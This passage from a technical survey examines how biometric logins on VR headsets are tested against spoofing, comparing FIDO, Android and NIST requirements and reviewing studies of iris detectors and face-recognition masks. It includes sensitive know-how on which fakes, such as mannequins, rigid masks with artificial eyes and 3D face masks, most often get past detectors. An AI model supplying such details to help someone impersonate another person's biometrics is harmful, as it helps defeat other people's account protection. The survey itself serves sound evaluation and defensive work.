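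The plus signs mark stricter laboratory testing of ordinary errors. For BioLevel 1+ and 2+, the laboratory tests 245 people (or at least 123 if it counts two eyes or several fingers of one person separately) against a false match rate limit of 1 in 10,000. For BioLevel 1 and 2, it tests 25 people against a limit of 1 in 100, and the maker must support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with its own data. One passage in FIDO's document gives BioLevel 2 the 1 in 10,000 laboratory limit, but this conflicts with the document's own table and cannot be right for a test of that size. Twenty-five people yield 300 different pairs, and by FIDO's calculation, a test with no false matches among them would show only that the rate is probably below about 0.5%.

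NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply to people logging in to US government services. They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. The previous limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update. Most of the protections against spoofing are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("shall"). The guidelines require PAD for face recognition but only recommend it for iris and fingerprint recognition. They also recommend a SAR below 7%. NIST bans voice recognition for this purpose. The guidelines mention gait as an example of a biometric trait but include no PAD rule for it.

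| | Android, Class 3 | FIDO | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory, depending on level | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match rate | 10% | 7% or 5%, depending on level | Under 5%, recommended |
| SAR | 7% overall, up to 40% for one kind of instrument | 15% or 7% for each kind, depending on level | Under 7%, recommended |
| Size of the spoofing test | At least 10 people, 10 attempts each | 15 people, 10 transactions each, for each of 14 kinds | Refers to ISO/IEC standards |

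Some of these figures are hard to compare because FIDO and Android count attempts differently. Sometimes a system doesn't respond to a fake at all, perhaps because it detected the fake or because the camera never found an eye. FIDO counts this as a failed attack, while Android leaves out attempts in which the device did not get enough data to try a match. If a tester presents a fake 100 times, gets no response 50 times for lack of data and gets in 7 times, the SAR is 7% by FIDO's count and 14% by Android's. The product would meet a 7% limit by FIDO's count but not by Android's. FIDO also lets a laboratory stop early and record 0% if the system has not responded at all to at least three instruments of one material.

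These versions are current as far as the published record shows. FIDO's document list, *Resource Documentation*, marked version 4.1 of its requirements as active in September 2025. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* still treated the 2025 revision as NIST's latest.

### Do these requirements fit headsets?

Android's test procedure wasn't written for headsets. The user enrols with the device held 20 to 80 centimetres straight in front of the face, and the tester presents fakes at the same range. These distances suit a phone, but a headset's eye cameras sit a few centimetres from the eye, so a fake at 20 centimetres would be outside the device. A tester can use Android's limits and formula for a headset but has to write a new procedure for presenting the fakes.

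FIDO's requirements are easier to adapt, because the maker describes the intended environment and the laboratory tests under those conditions. But they draw on ISO/IEC standards for testing mobile devices, and their examples are phones, fingerprint sensors and webcams. For the iris, FIDO suggests varying gaze and lighting between a user's ten genuine logins. Login in an enclosed headset depends less on room light and more on how the device fits, so a sensible test would have people take the headset off and put it on again between logins. FIDO lists instruments for the fingerprint, face, iris and voice. The maker of a login based on any other trait, such as gait or hand movement, has to propose its own list and get FIDO's approval.

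Some headset login systems, such as Optic ID, update the stored template after a successful login. Under FIDO's rules, laboratories let such a system adapt to its real user first and then switch adaptation off for the test. This keeps the results stable, but the test can't show whether an accepted fake would alter the template.

NIST's rules cover logins to online services, so they don't apply to simply unlocking a headset, but they become relevant when the headset authenticates the user to a server, as HoloLens 2 can. The biometric check must then be combined with a physical authenticator (something the user has), and the service must offer a non-biometric alternative. NIST also requires users to present the trait, and the system to compare it, for every authentication. Approving a login only because the headset has stayed on the same head since the last iris scan would not seem to meet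 this requirement.

### How many attempts are enough

Android requires at least ten enrolled people, with at least ten attempts against each. If 7 of those 100 attempts succeed, the measured spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is 7%, exactly the limit for Class 3. If all the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%, so the true rate could be half the limit or twice it.

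Even if an attack never succeeds in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be near 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in those attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Testers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 95% confidence at roughly 3 ÷ n after n independent attempts without a success. For a limit of 1%, they would need about 300 attempts without a success.

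FIDO's pass mark has the same uncertainty. Ten successes in 150 transactions is 6.7%, with an interval of about 4% to 12%. A login with a true attack success rate of 7% would have a roughly even chance of passing with any one kind of instrument. But it has to pass with all fourteen, and if the results were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000. FIDO expects makers to allow for this variation by aiming well below the limit.

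All these intervals assume that attempts are independent, but ten attempts against one person are not, because they involve the same eye, the same template and often the same instrument. If a fake of one person's iris works once, it is likely to work again. In the extreme case, each person's login either always accepts the fake or always rejects it. The 100 attempts then provide only ten independent observations, one per person, and zero successes would be compatible with about 26% of users being vulnerable.

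The seriousness of the problem depends on how the successful attacks are spread across people, which the SAR does not show. A SAR of 7% could come from seven successes against seven different people, which suggests a small weakness that everybody shares, or from seven successes against one person and none against the other nine, which suggests that most people are safe and a few are badly exposed.

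Bootstrapping takes the difference into account. The analyst draws ten people at random from the ten in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then redraws each chosen person's attempts in the same way and calculates the SAR of the resulting artificial test. FIDO calls for at least 1,000 repetitions. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on who took part. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 2% to 13% when the seven successes are against seven people, much like the simple interval, and from 0% to a little over 20% when all seven are against one person.

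FIDO prescribes this method for the false match and false non-match rates, where the upper end of an 80% interval has to be below the limit, but not for spoofing, where the laboratory only counts successes. Assessors should ask for each person's spoofing results, since the calculation is easy with them.

Making more attempts on the same people is a poor remedy. Android's table of sample sizes gives 385 attempts per person for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. At 30 seconds per attempt, testing ten people would take about 32 hours. The results would show very precisely how vulnerable those ten people are but add little about anyone else. A tester with time for 1,000 attempts learns more by making ten attempts on each of 100 people than by making 100 on each of ten.

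### Test designs that flatter a login

An average error rate can hide a detector's weakness against one attack instrument, even without a permissive rule such as Android's. The best detector that Kotwal and colleagues tested on their VRBiom headset recordings had an ACER of 3.11%, although it classified 33.68% of the mannequin images as bona fide. Mannequins supplied only 84 of the dataset's 1,104 attack videos, so the overall APCER was just 5.18%, with mannequins probably accounting for about half of it. Averaging the APCER with a BPCER of 1.04% brought the figure down to 3.11%. The 33.68% shows a weakness in the detector, but it is not a break-in rate, because a mannequin's eyes don't carry the user's iris pattern and a matcher might well have rejected them.

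Choosing a threshold on the test data makes the results look too good. In the invented scores earlier, 65 seemed a good threshold only after we had seen all twenty scores. The next group of strangers might include three who score 67, and that threshold would accept them. Developers have to set a product's threshold before its next user tries to log in, so a fair test chooses the threshold on one set of data and measures errors on another, as Kotwal and colleagues did. An EER measured on the test data is never a fair test in this sense, because its threshold comes from the same data.

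Researchers can also make a login look better than it is by measuring convenience at a lenient threshold and security at a strict one. FIDO prevents this by requiring the maker to set the threshold before the test and the laboratory to use that same setting for false matches, false non-matches and spoofs.

If the same people appear in the training and test data, a neural network may learn to recognise their particular eyes as genuine, or a particular mask as fake, without learning what distinguishes live eyes from fakes in general. The risk is greatest with video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If researchers split the frames at random, most of the test set will be near-copies of training frames. Kotwal and colleagues avoided this by keeping each person and each fake identity in only one part of the data, but they treated frames as independent. Their 47,548 test frames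 come from only 732 videos, and the genuine videos show only about a third of the 25 participants, so a confidence interval calculated from the number of frames would be far too narrow.

Even if the training and test data come from different people, a test that uses only the kinds of fake found in the training data measures only how well the detector handles attacks its builders anticipated. Leaving one kind of fake out of the training data and testing on it gives a better idea of how the detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

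Papers on behavioural logins often present random strangers as attackers. In *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024) trained a login based on eye movements on data from 6,747 people and tested it on 2,455 others. At a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, it rejected real users 2.4% of the time. They conclude that gaze can be as accurate as FIDO requires, and the result supports this for ordinary errors. But the 5.7 million "impostor" comparisons behind the result pair recordings of ordinary participants, none of whom was trying to pass as anyone else, so the experiment didn't measure a SAR, which FIDO also requires.

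Biometrics has long used the word "impostor" for trials that compare samples from different people. The current ISO/IEC vocabulary, which FIDO reproduces, prefers "non-mated comparison" because these trials do not accurately represent a system facing real impostors. FIDO adds that the false match rate does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack, and NIST gives the same reason for not accepting biometrics on their own. When a paper reports a very low impostor acceptance rate, the first thing to check is whether the impostors knew whom they were meant to impersonate.

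### What a test report should contain

The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on testing and reporting, a later part of the standard that defines presentation attacks, sets out what testers should disclose. The Biometrics Security iTC, which works on security evaluations of biometric products, commented on NIST's draft guidelines that the relevant clause of the 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little guidance on how to test. Two laboratories can therefore follow the reporting rules and still run tests of very different severity, though readers can notice the difference from the details they report.

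FIDO's list of reporting items, much of it taken from the ISO/IEC standards, is a practical guide to what to look for. It asks for the number of people, the number of instruments and materials, the number of transactions and the SAR of the most successful kind of instrument. It also covers things that papers on headsets could easily leave out:

- how much the testers knew about the PAD method they were trying to defeat
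- how experienced the people presenting the fakes were, and whether they also had other roles in the test
- how much effort the instruments took to make, and how many times the testers used each one
- the order of genuine and fake presentations
- what the system does after a user has failed every attempt

A SAR of 2% from experienced testers who knew how the detector worked is much stronger evidence than a SAR of 0% from students handling fakes for the first time.

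## Testing iris recognition against physical fakes

To pass an iris login, a fake must get past both the detector that looks for fakes and the matcher that compares the sample with the template. Researchers have tested both on headset images, but separately. One large experiment without fakes measured how often matchers recognise real users, and another measured how often detectors alone catch fakes. Neither gives a spoof acceptance rate (SAR), so an assessor has to infer from separate results how a fake might fare against a complete login.

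### Why headset images are hard to match

A headset camera views the eye at an angle, which stretches the iris texture unevenly, whereas a border-gate scanner photographs an eye looking straight at it in steady light. Kotwal, Ulucan and colleagues (2024) point out in *VRBiom* that a headset's fit also depends on the distance between the wearer's eyes and the shape of the nose bridge, so the cameras frame a slightly different region on each face. In their Meta Quest Pro recordings, the iris averaged less than 60 pixels across, and common eye-finding software could not locate the eye reliably.

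Eyelids, eyelashes and glasses also obscure the iris. In dim light, the pupil widens and squeezes the iris into a narrower ring, so the same eye has a different texture in a dark scene than in a bright one.

*ImmerIris* (Mi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these difficulties matter. The team photographed the eyes of 546 people with a Skyworth headset that has near-infrared cameras at the side. Each person looked in turn at nine squares on the display, with the screen at 11 levels of brightness. The headset took five pictures of each eye for every combination of square and brightness, or 990 pictures per person. The team discarded 7.5% of the pictures, mostly because software could not find an iris in them, and kept 499,791. About 42% of those still had at least one defect, such as a drooping lid, a reflection or motion blur. The error rates below exclude the discarded pictures,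 which a working login would have to retake.

The team first ran a long-established method on both conventional and headset images. The method outlines the iris, unwraps the ring into a rectangular strip, measures the strip with Gabor filters, and stores the results as bits. With the false match rate held at 1 in 100,000, it rejected genuine users in 5.24% of comparisons on conventional images and 85.47% on headset images with no restriction on gaze, lighting or quality.

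Unwrapping is a weak point because a small mistake in outlining an oval, half-covered iris shifts the texture in the whole strip. Mi and colleagues therefore built a matcher that skips this step. It crops a square around the iris, with a small margin, and passes it to a type of neural network developed for face recognition. They trained it on headset images of 380 people and tested it on images of the other 166.

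| Matcher and test images | False non-match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters, conventional images | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Gabor filters, unrestricted headset images | 64.3% | 85.5% |
| Best earlier network, retrained on headset images, unrestricted | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Mi and colleagues' network, unrestricted headset images | 24.0% | 50.8% |
| Mi and colleagues' network, headset images with the same gaze and no defects | 1.6% | 5.2% |

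*The figures are averages of the left and right eyes.*

At the stricter setting, the new matcher closed a little over two fifths of the gap between conventional and unrestricted headset images, but it still rejected the real user half the time. An earlier network did marginally better after the team retrained it on the same headset data. Before that, when trained only on conventional images, it had rejected the real user 90.9% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on a large number of headset images. Skipping the unwrapping step helped less, as the team's own network rejected the real user 55.2% of the time with unwrapping and 50.8% without it.

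Differences in gaze direction caused the most false rejections. When the team compared clean images taken with the eye pointing in different directions, their matcher rejected about 43% of genuine pairs at the stricter setting. It rejected about 8% when both images showed a wide pupil, and about 16% when one was taken with a dark screen and the other with a bright one. When gaze stayed fixed and the images had no defects (last row of the table), the headset did as well as the conventional camera with the old method. A login that gives the wearer a target to look at, as Optic ID does with its icon, avoids much of this problem. The 50.8% figure is closer to what a system might face if it tried to recognise wearers unobtrusively while they looked around.

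These figures don't describe any product. Apple, for example, developed Optic ID with more than a billion images and controls the cameras and the lighting, so its results may differ. The participants in *ImmerIris* were Asian adults aged 20 to 40, so results may also differ for older users and other populations.

Mi and colleagues tested no fakes, but their results bear on spoofing because they could affect where a headset maker sets the match threshold. A maker whose matcher rejects too many real users can lower the threshold or store several templates for different gaze directions, and either change makes it easier for a fake to match. But a poor view of the eye also degrades the image of a fake, which may then match less often. Only a test that presents good fakes to a working headset matcher can show which effect is larger.

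### What the VRBiom experiment did

Kotwal and colleagues tested the detector, the other part of the login, on near-infrared videos from their VRBiom dataset. The 25 participants were aged 18 to 50, had varied skin tones and eye colours, and each attended one session of about 20 minutes. They looked steadily at a virtual object, let their gaze wander, and kept their eyes half closed. They did each of these three times with glasses and three times without. A separate camera recorded each eye, giving 36 videos per person and 900 in all.

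To record the 1,104 attack videos, the team placed the headset on 92 attack instruments of six types, using masks and mannequins as heads. The types differ in both the eye and the material around it, because the detectors worked on the whole periocular region.

The team tried two neural networks. ResNet-34 has about 34 million adjustable parameters. MobileFaceNet, which its designers intended for phones and other small devices, has about 1.2 million. The team trained each in three ways:

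- from scratch, using only the VRBiom training videos
- with a fixed network already trained for face recognition, adding a small classifier and training only that
- by fine-tuning, which starts from the face recognition network and adjusts all of it

They set each detector's threshold where its two error rates were equal on a separate validation set. The first six rows of this table give the share of attack frames in the test set that each detector classified as bona fide.

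| Type of instrument (number made) | ResNet, scratch | Mobile, scratch | ResNet, fixed | Mobile, fixed | ResNet, fine-tuned | Mobile, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannequins (7) | 2.44% | 12.09% | 48.59% | 7.31% | 28.03% | 33.68% |
| Rigid masks with their own eyes (10) | 0.42% | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Rigid masks with artificial eyes (14) | 61.60% | 63.82% | 33.79% | 38.13% | 17.87% | 9.44% |
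| Flexible masks with printed eyes (20) | 13.88% | 0.66% | 18.77% | 1.34% | 2.07% | 0% |
| Silicone masks with artificial eyes (16) | 1.50% | 4.62% | 20.32% | 6.37% | 15.00% | 4.68% |
| Prints of participants' eyes (25) | 0% | 0.03% | 8.97% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| APCER as reported | 11.41% | 8.96% | 21.71% | 7.65% | 8.19% | 5.18% |
| Simple mean of the six types | 13.3% | 13.5% | 25.5% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
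| BPCER | 7.34% | 4.68% | 19.21% | 5.81% | 4.43% | 1.04% |

The fine-tuned MobileFaceNet had the lowest rates of both missed attacks (APCER) and false alarms (BPCER). It did better than the network with almost 28 times as many parameters, which is good news for headset makers because a detector has to run on the headset's own processor alongside all its other software.

No training method made the models reliable against every type of fake. Trained from scratch, MobileFaceNet missed 63.82% of the frames showing rigid masks with artificial eyes, and ResNet missed 61.60%. Fine-tuning reduced MobileFaceNet's miss rate on these masks to 9.44% but raised its miss rate on mannequins from 12.09% to 33.68%. A developer who tested only with masks would have seen the improvement but not the worse results on mannequins.

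### How far to trust the VRBiom figures

The best detector's reported overall APCER of 5.18% is lower than its results on the separate attack types suggest. The paper defines overall APCER as the average across attack categories, but this detector's six rates add up to 47.80%, an average of about 8%. The simple mean is also higher than the reported figure for the other five detectors. The team most likely pooled all the attack frames and calculated the share that each detector missed, which gives more weight to the types with more videos. Participants' prints and flexible masks with printed eyes make up almost half of the attack videos, and the best detector missed none of their frames, so they lower its pooled figure.

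An attacker can choose the most effective type of fake, so a model's worst result is a better guide to risk than an average. By that measure, the fine-tuned ResNet does slightly better than MobileFaceNet. Its worst error rate is 28.03%, on mannequins, compared with 33.68% for MobileFaceNet, although ResNet's overall errors are about twice as high.

Even the figures for each type of fake come from very few objects. The team divided seven mannequins among training, validation and test data, which leaves two or three for the test. A miss rate of about a third could mean that one mannequin out of three fooled the detector almost every time, or that all of them fooled it some of the time. In the first case, an attacker with the right mannequin would nearly always get past the detector.

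As with the mannequins, a matcher would probably have rejected most of these instruments, because they don't reproduce an enrolled person's iris. Only the prints of participants' own eyes do, and five of the six detectors missed at most 0.03% of those frames. This is the experiment's most reassuring result, but it has two limitations. The team did not check whether the prints were good enough to match, so some may have been harmless even without a detector. The test data also contain prints of only about eight people. If each person's print either always works or always fails, no successes among eight people is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 31%.

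The detectors also received very little iris detail, because the team shrank each 400-pixel frame to 112 pixels, leaving the average iris less than 17 pixels wide. At that size, a detector probably relies mostly on skin, lids, lashes and the edges of a mask. Those cues would work well against a mask on a stand, but perhaps less well against an attacker who wears the headset and covers only the eye, because most of the frame would then show real skin. VRBiom has no recordings of such an attack.

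The thresholds used in the table are fairly lenient. When the team tightened them until fewer than 1% of attack frames passed, the BPCER, the share of genuine frames rejected, approached 50% in some experiments. A headset takes many frames per second and could require several good ones, but frames taken a moment apart tend to have the same reflection or drooping eyelid, so a user whose glasses cause reflections could fail repeatedly.

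The experiment also evaluated each frame separately, without using changes between frames. A live pupil reacts to light, and a live eye is never completely still. A detector that tracks the eye over time could use these signs, as part of the liveness checks based on eye movement. The single-frame results may therefore understate how well a good headset detector could perform.

The results may also overstate how well detectors work for other reasons. All the recordings come from one model of headset, and each person was recorded in a single session, so the dataset doesn't show how well a detector works with a different camera or with the same user a month later. The test used new objects, but all six types of instrument were also in the training data.

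### What the LivDet-Iris competitions found

The best-known independent test of iris detectors outside headsets is the LivDet-Iris competition. Its organisers run other people's detectors on data the developers do not have. IAPR, the International Association for Pattern Recognition, announced the 2025 competition as the sixth.

Detectors did poorly in earlier competitions. In 2020 the winner missed 59.1% of attacks at a BPCER of 0.46%, according to Biometric Update's *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress*. Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues (2023), in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)*, used 13,332 samples with eight types of attack, including prints, doll eyes and computer-generated irises. The best average error was 22.15% or 37.31%, depending on how the organisers weighted the results. The choice of average also made a considerable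 difference with VRBiom.

The 2025 competition had two parts. In the first, the organisers ran the software on three sets of images. One set came from PayEye, a company that sells iris payment systems, and showed physical attacks it had met or expected, such as paper prints, e-book reader screens and doll eyes. Another contained morphed irises, which are images blended from two people's irises so that both might match. The University of Notre Dame's *Biometrics Database Release Agreement* (2025) lists this set as the data for the second task. The last set contained textured contact lenses made with modern printing methods. In the second part, laboratory staff tried to spoof complete systems, with real people and physical fakes.

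Dermalog, a German biometrics company, came first in all four evaluations. Its software detected the modern contact lenses with 99.99% accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*, which does not give the false alarm rate at that setting. The organisers concluded that current methods can handle advanced lenses but that payment conditions and morphs are still difficult.

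The payment task is the most relevant of these results to headsets, because its fakes are the kind an impostor might bring. Morphs matter much less, because they are mainly a danger where an applicant can submit an image for enrolment, and a headset takes its own picture of the user's eye. The system test is the best model for testing a finished headset, since it includes the camera and the person presenting the fake, but Dermalog was the only entrant. The other entries in the first part came from universities, so the competition gives no information about the detectors in Apple's, Samsung's or Magic Leap's headsets.

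### Fakes that were missing from the training data

Three 2026 studies of conventional iris images left one type of fake out of the training data, then tested detectors on it. In all three, detectors that work well on familiar fakes did badly on the omitted type.

In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) used DenseNet-121, the type of network behind one of the runner-up entries in LivDet-Iris 2025. When they trained it on every attack type in the test, it missed 0.68% of attacks at a BPCER of 1%. When they left out one attack type at a time, it missed 77.77% on average at the same BPCER. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they used 20,000 training images in the first case and fewer than 800 in the second. But the miss rate ranged from 23% to 99% depending on the attack type, so the smaller training set can't be the only cause.

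*Diff-IrisPAD* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a much larger collection, with five detectors and eight types of attack. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set Iris* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested five foundation models on 81,024 near-infrared images. Foundation models are large general-purpose image networks that researchers adapt to specific tasks. The paper reported equal error rates, where 50% is no better than chance.

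| Type left out of training | Dowling and colleagues: attacks missed at BPCER 1% | Sharma and colleagues: attacks missed at BPCER 0.5–5% | Anand and colleagues: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper prints | 55% | 15–44% | 41–52% |
| Textured contact lenses | 92% | 96–99% | 50% |
| Artificial eyes | 99% | No separate figure | Not in the data |
| Computer-generated irises | 98% | 46–60% | 32–50% |
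| A combination of two other types | 23% | 0–7% | Not in the data |

The last row helps to explain the others. Dowling and colleagues left prints of eyes wearing textured lenses out of the training data but kept ordinary prints and ordinary textured lenses. Sharma and colleagues left out a type that combines prints with electronic displays but kept prints and displays. In both studies, the detectors caught the combined type the most often of all the withheld types, or nearly the most often. An unfamiliar fake is apparently much less of a problem if it combines familiar ones, but sharing one element with a familiar fake may not be enough. When Dowling and colleagues left out textured lenses, the detector missed 92% of them, even though the training data still contained prints of eyes wearing such lenses.

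Familiarity with lenses may also explain why Dermalog detected 99.99% of modern lenses while academic detectors missed more than 90% of them. A company that expects lenses will have trained its software on them. But Dermalog's software is proprietary, and its training data was not disclosed in the competition.

Anand and colleagues tested new types of fake and new sources of images separately, and the new sources were often easier. When they left a whole dataset out of training, with its own cameras and people, the best adapted model had an equal error rate of 1.8% on one of the ten datasets and below 5% on two others. But on a dataset of computer-generated irises, every model stayed at about 50%. Adapting the models to iris images frequently helped with new datasets but often made the results worse for new types of attack. The failures remained when the team repeated parts of the work with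 the iris cut out of the picture and with complete retraining.

Developers train general-purpose image models to ignore small changes in texture, lighting and sensor noise so that the models can, for example, recognise a chair in bad light. Printing and patterned contact lenses leave small changes in texture, so the models may tend to discard the evidence that a detector needs.

### Attempts to catch unfamiliar fakes

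One way around the problem is to train a detector only on genuine images, as Sharma and colleagues did with 28,056 of them. Their detector blurs and degrades each new image, tries to reconstruct it as a genuine iris, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an attack. They also set the threshold using only genuine images, so the detector had no information about any attack in the test.

It let through 49.84% of 50,612 attacks and rejected 11.19% of genuine samples (its BPCER), so it would be of little use by itself as a login check. Results again varied widely by type of attack. The detector missed 82% of contact lenses and 47% of prints, but less than 1% of a category the team calls artefacts. The five conventionally trained detectors had missed 72% to 87% of artefacts when that category was new to them. The two approaches fail on different attacks, so a product might gain from using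 both, though it would raise more false alarms.

Dowling and colleagues trained their network to concentrate on the regions of iris images that people looked at when checking for signs of a fake. The regions came from eye-tracking recordings of these examiners, not of headset wearers. The best version reduced the average share of missed attacks from 78% to 67%. The share fell from 55% to 19% for unfamiliar prints and from 99% to 63% for unfamiliar artificial eyes. Using regions that people had marked by hand brought no improvement on average. The gain on prints is large enough to matter, but the detector is still a weak defence against artificial eyes.

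Better sensors may improve detection of fakes more than better training. Ramachandra and Venkatesh (2025), in *SpectralrisPAD*, photographed eyes at five near-infrared wavelengths between 800 and 980 nanometres. Living tissue reflects these wavelengths in different proportions from paper, a screen or the pigment in a lens, so a fake that resembles a real eye at one wavelength may not at another. In tests on unfamiliar attacks, using their collection of 18,848 images, their method did better than the five others they compared it with. However, it depends on a custom sensor. A headset maker would need to fit LEDs of several wavelengths close to the eye, use a camera that responds to all of them, and take the pictures quickly enough that the eye doesn't move in between.

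### What carries over to headsets

The poor results for contact lenses matter less for a headset login than for a border gate, because an ordinary patterned lens doesn't carry the owner's iris pattern and the matcher should reject it. The same is largely true of other types of fake in these collections, such as computer-generated irises that belong to nobody. Prints and artificial eyes are more relevant, because either could in principle carry the owner's pattern. Dowling and colleagues' ordinary detector missed 55% of prints and 99% of artificial eyes when it hadn't been trained on those types.

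Dowling and colleagues and Anand and colleagues both include diseased eyes among the attacks because they look unlike ordinary irises. On a headset, however, someone with a cataract or a damaged iris is a legitimate user. A detector that learned to treat such eyes as attacks would score well on these datasets but lock that person out, so headset tests should count diseased eyes among the bona fide presentations.

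The percentages don't carry over to headsets, because all three studies used mainly pictures taken from the front by conventional iris cameras. Anand and colleagues' results suggest that a detector can still work with a different camera when the images are otherwise similar, but a headset's oblique, low-resolution view differs more from conventional images than their near-infrared datasets differ from each other. Mi and colleagues found that matchers trained on conventional images failed on headset images, and there is little reason to expect detectors to do better. A headset maker who buys a detector with good LivDet-Iris results needs to test it again, and probably retrain it, on images from its own headset.

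The difference between familiar and unfamiliar types probably carries over, since it arises from how the detectors learn and not from the camera. This suggests that the best VRBiom detector's 5.18% is optimistic for a new kind of fake. The dataset would allow a harder test, but leaving out one of the six types at a time would not be enough, because two of them use artificial eyeballs and two use prints. To test a detector on an unfamiliar artificial eye, a tester would need to leave out both types that contain one.

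An assessor can ask a maker which types of fake the developers used for training, and how well the detector did on a type they had held back. A maker who can give only an overall accuracy figure has probably tested only familiar fakes. The assessor can also ask for results with glasses and with partly closed eyes, since makers are most tempted to relax the detector in these conditions to keep genuine users happy.

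## Testing face recognition when the headset covers the face

An iris camera inside a headset may get a poor view of the iris, but no camera can see the whole face while the headset is on. The headset hides the upper half of the face from outside cameras, and its inward cameras see only the eyes and, on some models, the mouth. In *Metaverse CAN*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared login methods for virtual worlds and found face recognition a bad fit because it needs an outside camera, is open to spoofing and interrupts what the wearer is doing.

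A headset login can still use face recognition in three ways. The headset can check the parts of the face that its own cameras capture, a phone or computer can check the face before the user puts the headset on, or a remote service can check either the wearer through another camera or a generated avatar. Spoofing attacks target a different sensor in each case, so each case needs separate evidence that the defences work.

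### Recognition from inside the headset

The Meta Quest Pro has five inward-facing infrared cameras, and Cayir and colleagues report that it captures raw images of the face to work out the wearer's expression. Apps receive much less detail. According to *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* (2024), each request to the headset's face-tracking software returns 63 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each facial movement, such as dropping the jaw or raising the left inner eyebrow. Avatars use these values, called blendshapes, to copy the wearer's expressions. A login built as an ordinary app can therefore compare facial movements but not appearance.

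People's faces move differently enough to identify them. In *FacialMotionID*, Castro, Hanisch and colleagues (2025) recorded 116 people reciting nursery rhymes and making happy, angry and fearful faces in three models of headset. From facial movement alone, their best network identified people correctly 98% of the time on the Pico 4 Enterprise, 94% on the HTC Vive Pro Eye and 88% on the Quest Pro, compared with 2% by chance. These figures are on the high side because the team split each person's repetitions at random between training and test data, and the headset often sat the same way in both. The team also found that people could still be identified in a later session and on a different headset.

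*Secure and Usable Authentication Using Avatar Expression Blendshapes in Virtual Reality* (Nagai, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a login based on the Quest Pro's expression blendshape values. Twenty people in their twenties made each of six expressions 20 times, for five seconds at a time. The smile worked best, with an equal error rate of 0.17% when the network had trained on the same people and 1.67% when it had not. Sadness gave error rates of 10% to 12%. The test on people the network had not trained on used only four people in each of five rounds, which gives six pairs of people per round and 30 in total.

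Nagai and colleagues write in their poster that expression login is highly resistant to observation attacks. They evaluated only recognition and usability, so the strangers they tested were other participants smiling in their own way, not people who had studied the user's smile. The claim may also be too optimistic, because many headsets leave the wearer's mouth visible, and an avatar that follows the same 63 numbers the login uses shows the whole expression to everyone else in the virtual room.

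Another risk is that an app could record the facial expressions an expression login depends on. Jarin, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *BehaVR*, logged sensor data from 20 people using 20 commercial apps with a Quest Pro, and found facial expression among the strongest identifiers. Apps running on the headset need permission to read this data, but the apps in the study ran on a PC through the SteamVR platform, where no such check applied. Social apps have a legitimate reason to read it, since they use it to animate avatars, but any of them could end up holding such a recording.

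Smart glasses cover less of the face than headsets and can measure other parts of it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes C-Auth, which uses a downward-facing camera to compare the contours of the nose and cheeks, and SonicID, which uses ultrasonic echoes from the face. According to the survey, the practical difficulty is that the same person wears the glasses a little differently each time.

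Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete face login inside a headset against a photograph, screen, mask or generated video. The VRBiom experiment with masks comes closest, but it tested detectors for the eye region and had no matcher.

### Recognition before the headset goes on

Users can unlock some headsets, such as Meta's, from a phone, and this may depend on the phone's face login. A fake face then has to pass the phone's face check, so spoofing tests on phones are directly relevant.

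*UiAs* (2026) reports a worrying result from tests on phones and tablets from four manufacturers, with three models from each. One participant enrolled, and another then put on a detailed three-dimensional mask of the first person's face and tried to unlock the device, with 30 attempts per device. Flat fakes failed, but the masks succeeded in 64.17% of attempts on average, ranging from 11 out of 30 on the most resistant model to 25 out of 30 on the least. Success meant being accepted as the owner, so these are spoof acceptance rates, and their average is well above the 40% that Android's weakest class permits for one kind of attack instrument.

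Even a good phone check only verifies who was holding the phone, and someone else may then put on the headset. No public spoofing test seems to cover that handover.

### Telling a face from a copy

A depth check would produce the same split between flat fakes and masks, although the phones in *UiAs* may have used other methods. One common type of depth camera projects a pattern of infrared dots and calculates distance from how far each dot appears to shift. The nose on a real face is closer to the camera than the cheeks, whereas the dots on a photograph or screen all lie on one plane, or on a smooth curve if the paper bends. A mask with the right shape gives the right depths, so depth alone cannot expose it. According to Apple's account, cited by CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology, the iPhone's TrueDepth camera also takes its flat and depth pictures in a random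 order and projects a pattern specific to the device. This makes an old recording hard to reuse.

Infrared images reveal differences in material. A phone screen emits little infrared light, so the face it displays largely disappears, and many printing inks lose contrast. But some mask materials reflect infrared much as skin does, so they are harder to detect this way.

Movement checks test for movements that a rigid copy cannot make, such as blinking. A video can show blinking, so the system has to present an unpredictable challenge. CITeR, following ISO/IEC, distinguishes involuntary responses, such as the pupil's reaction to a random change in light, from voluntary ones, such as smiling on request. Neither is conclusive, because someone wearing a mask with eye openings has live eyes behind it, and generated video that responds in real time may be able to smile when asked.

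Only some of these checks are possible when the headset covers the face. The table is based on what each sensor can capture, not on measured error rates.

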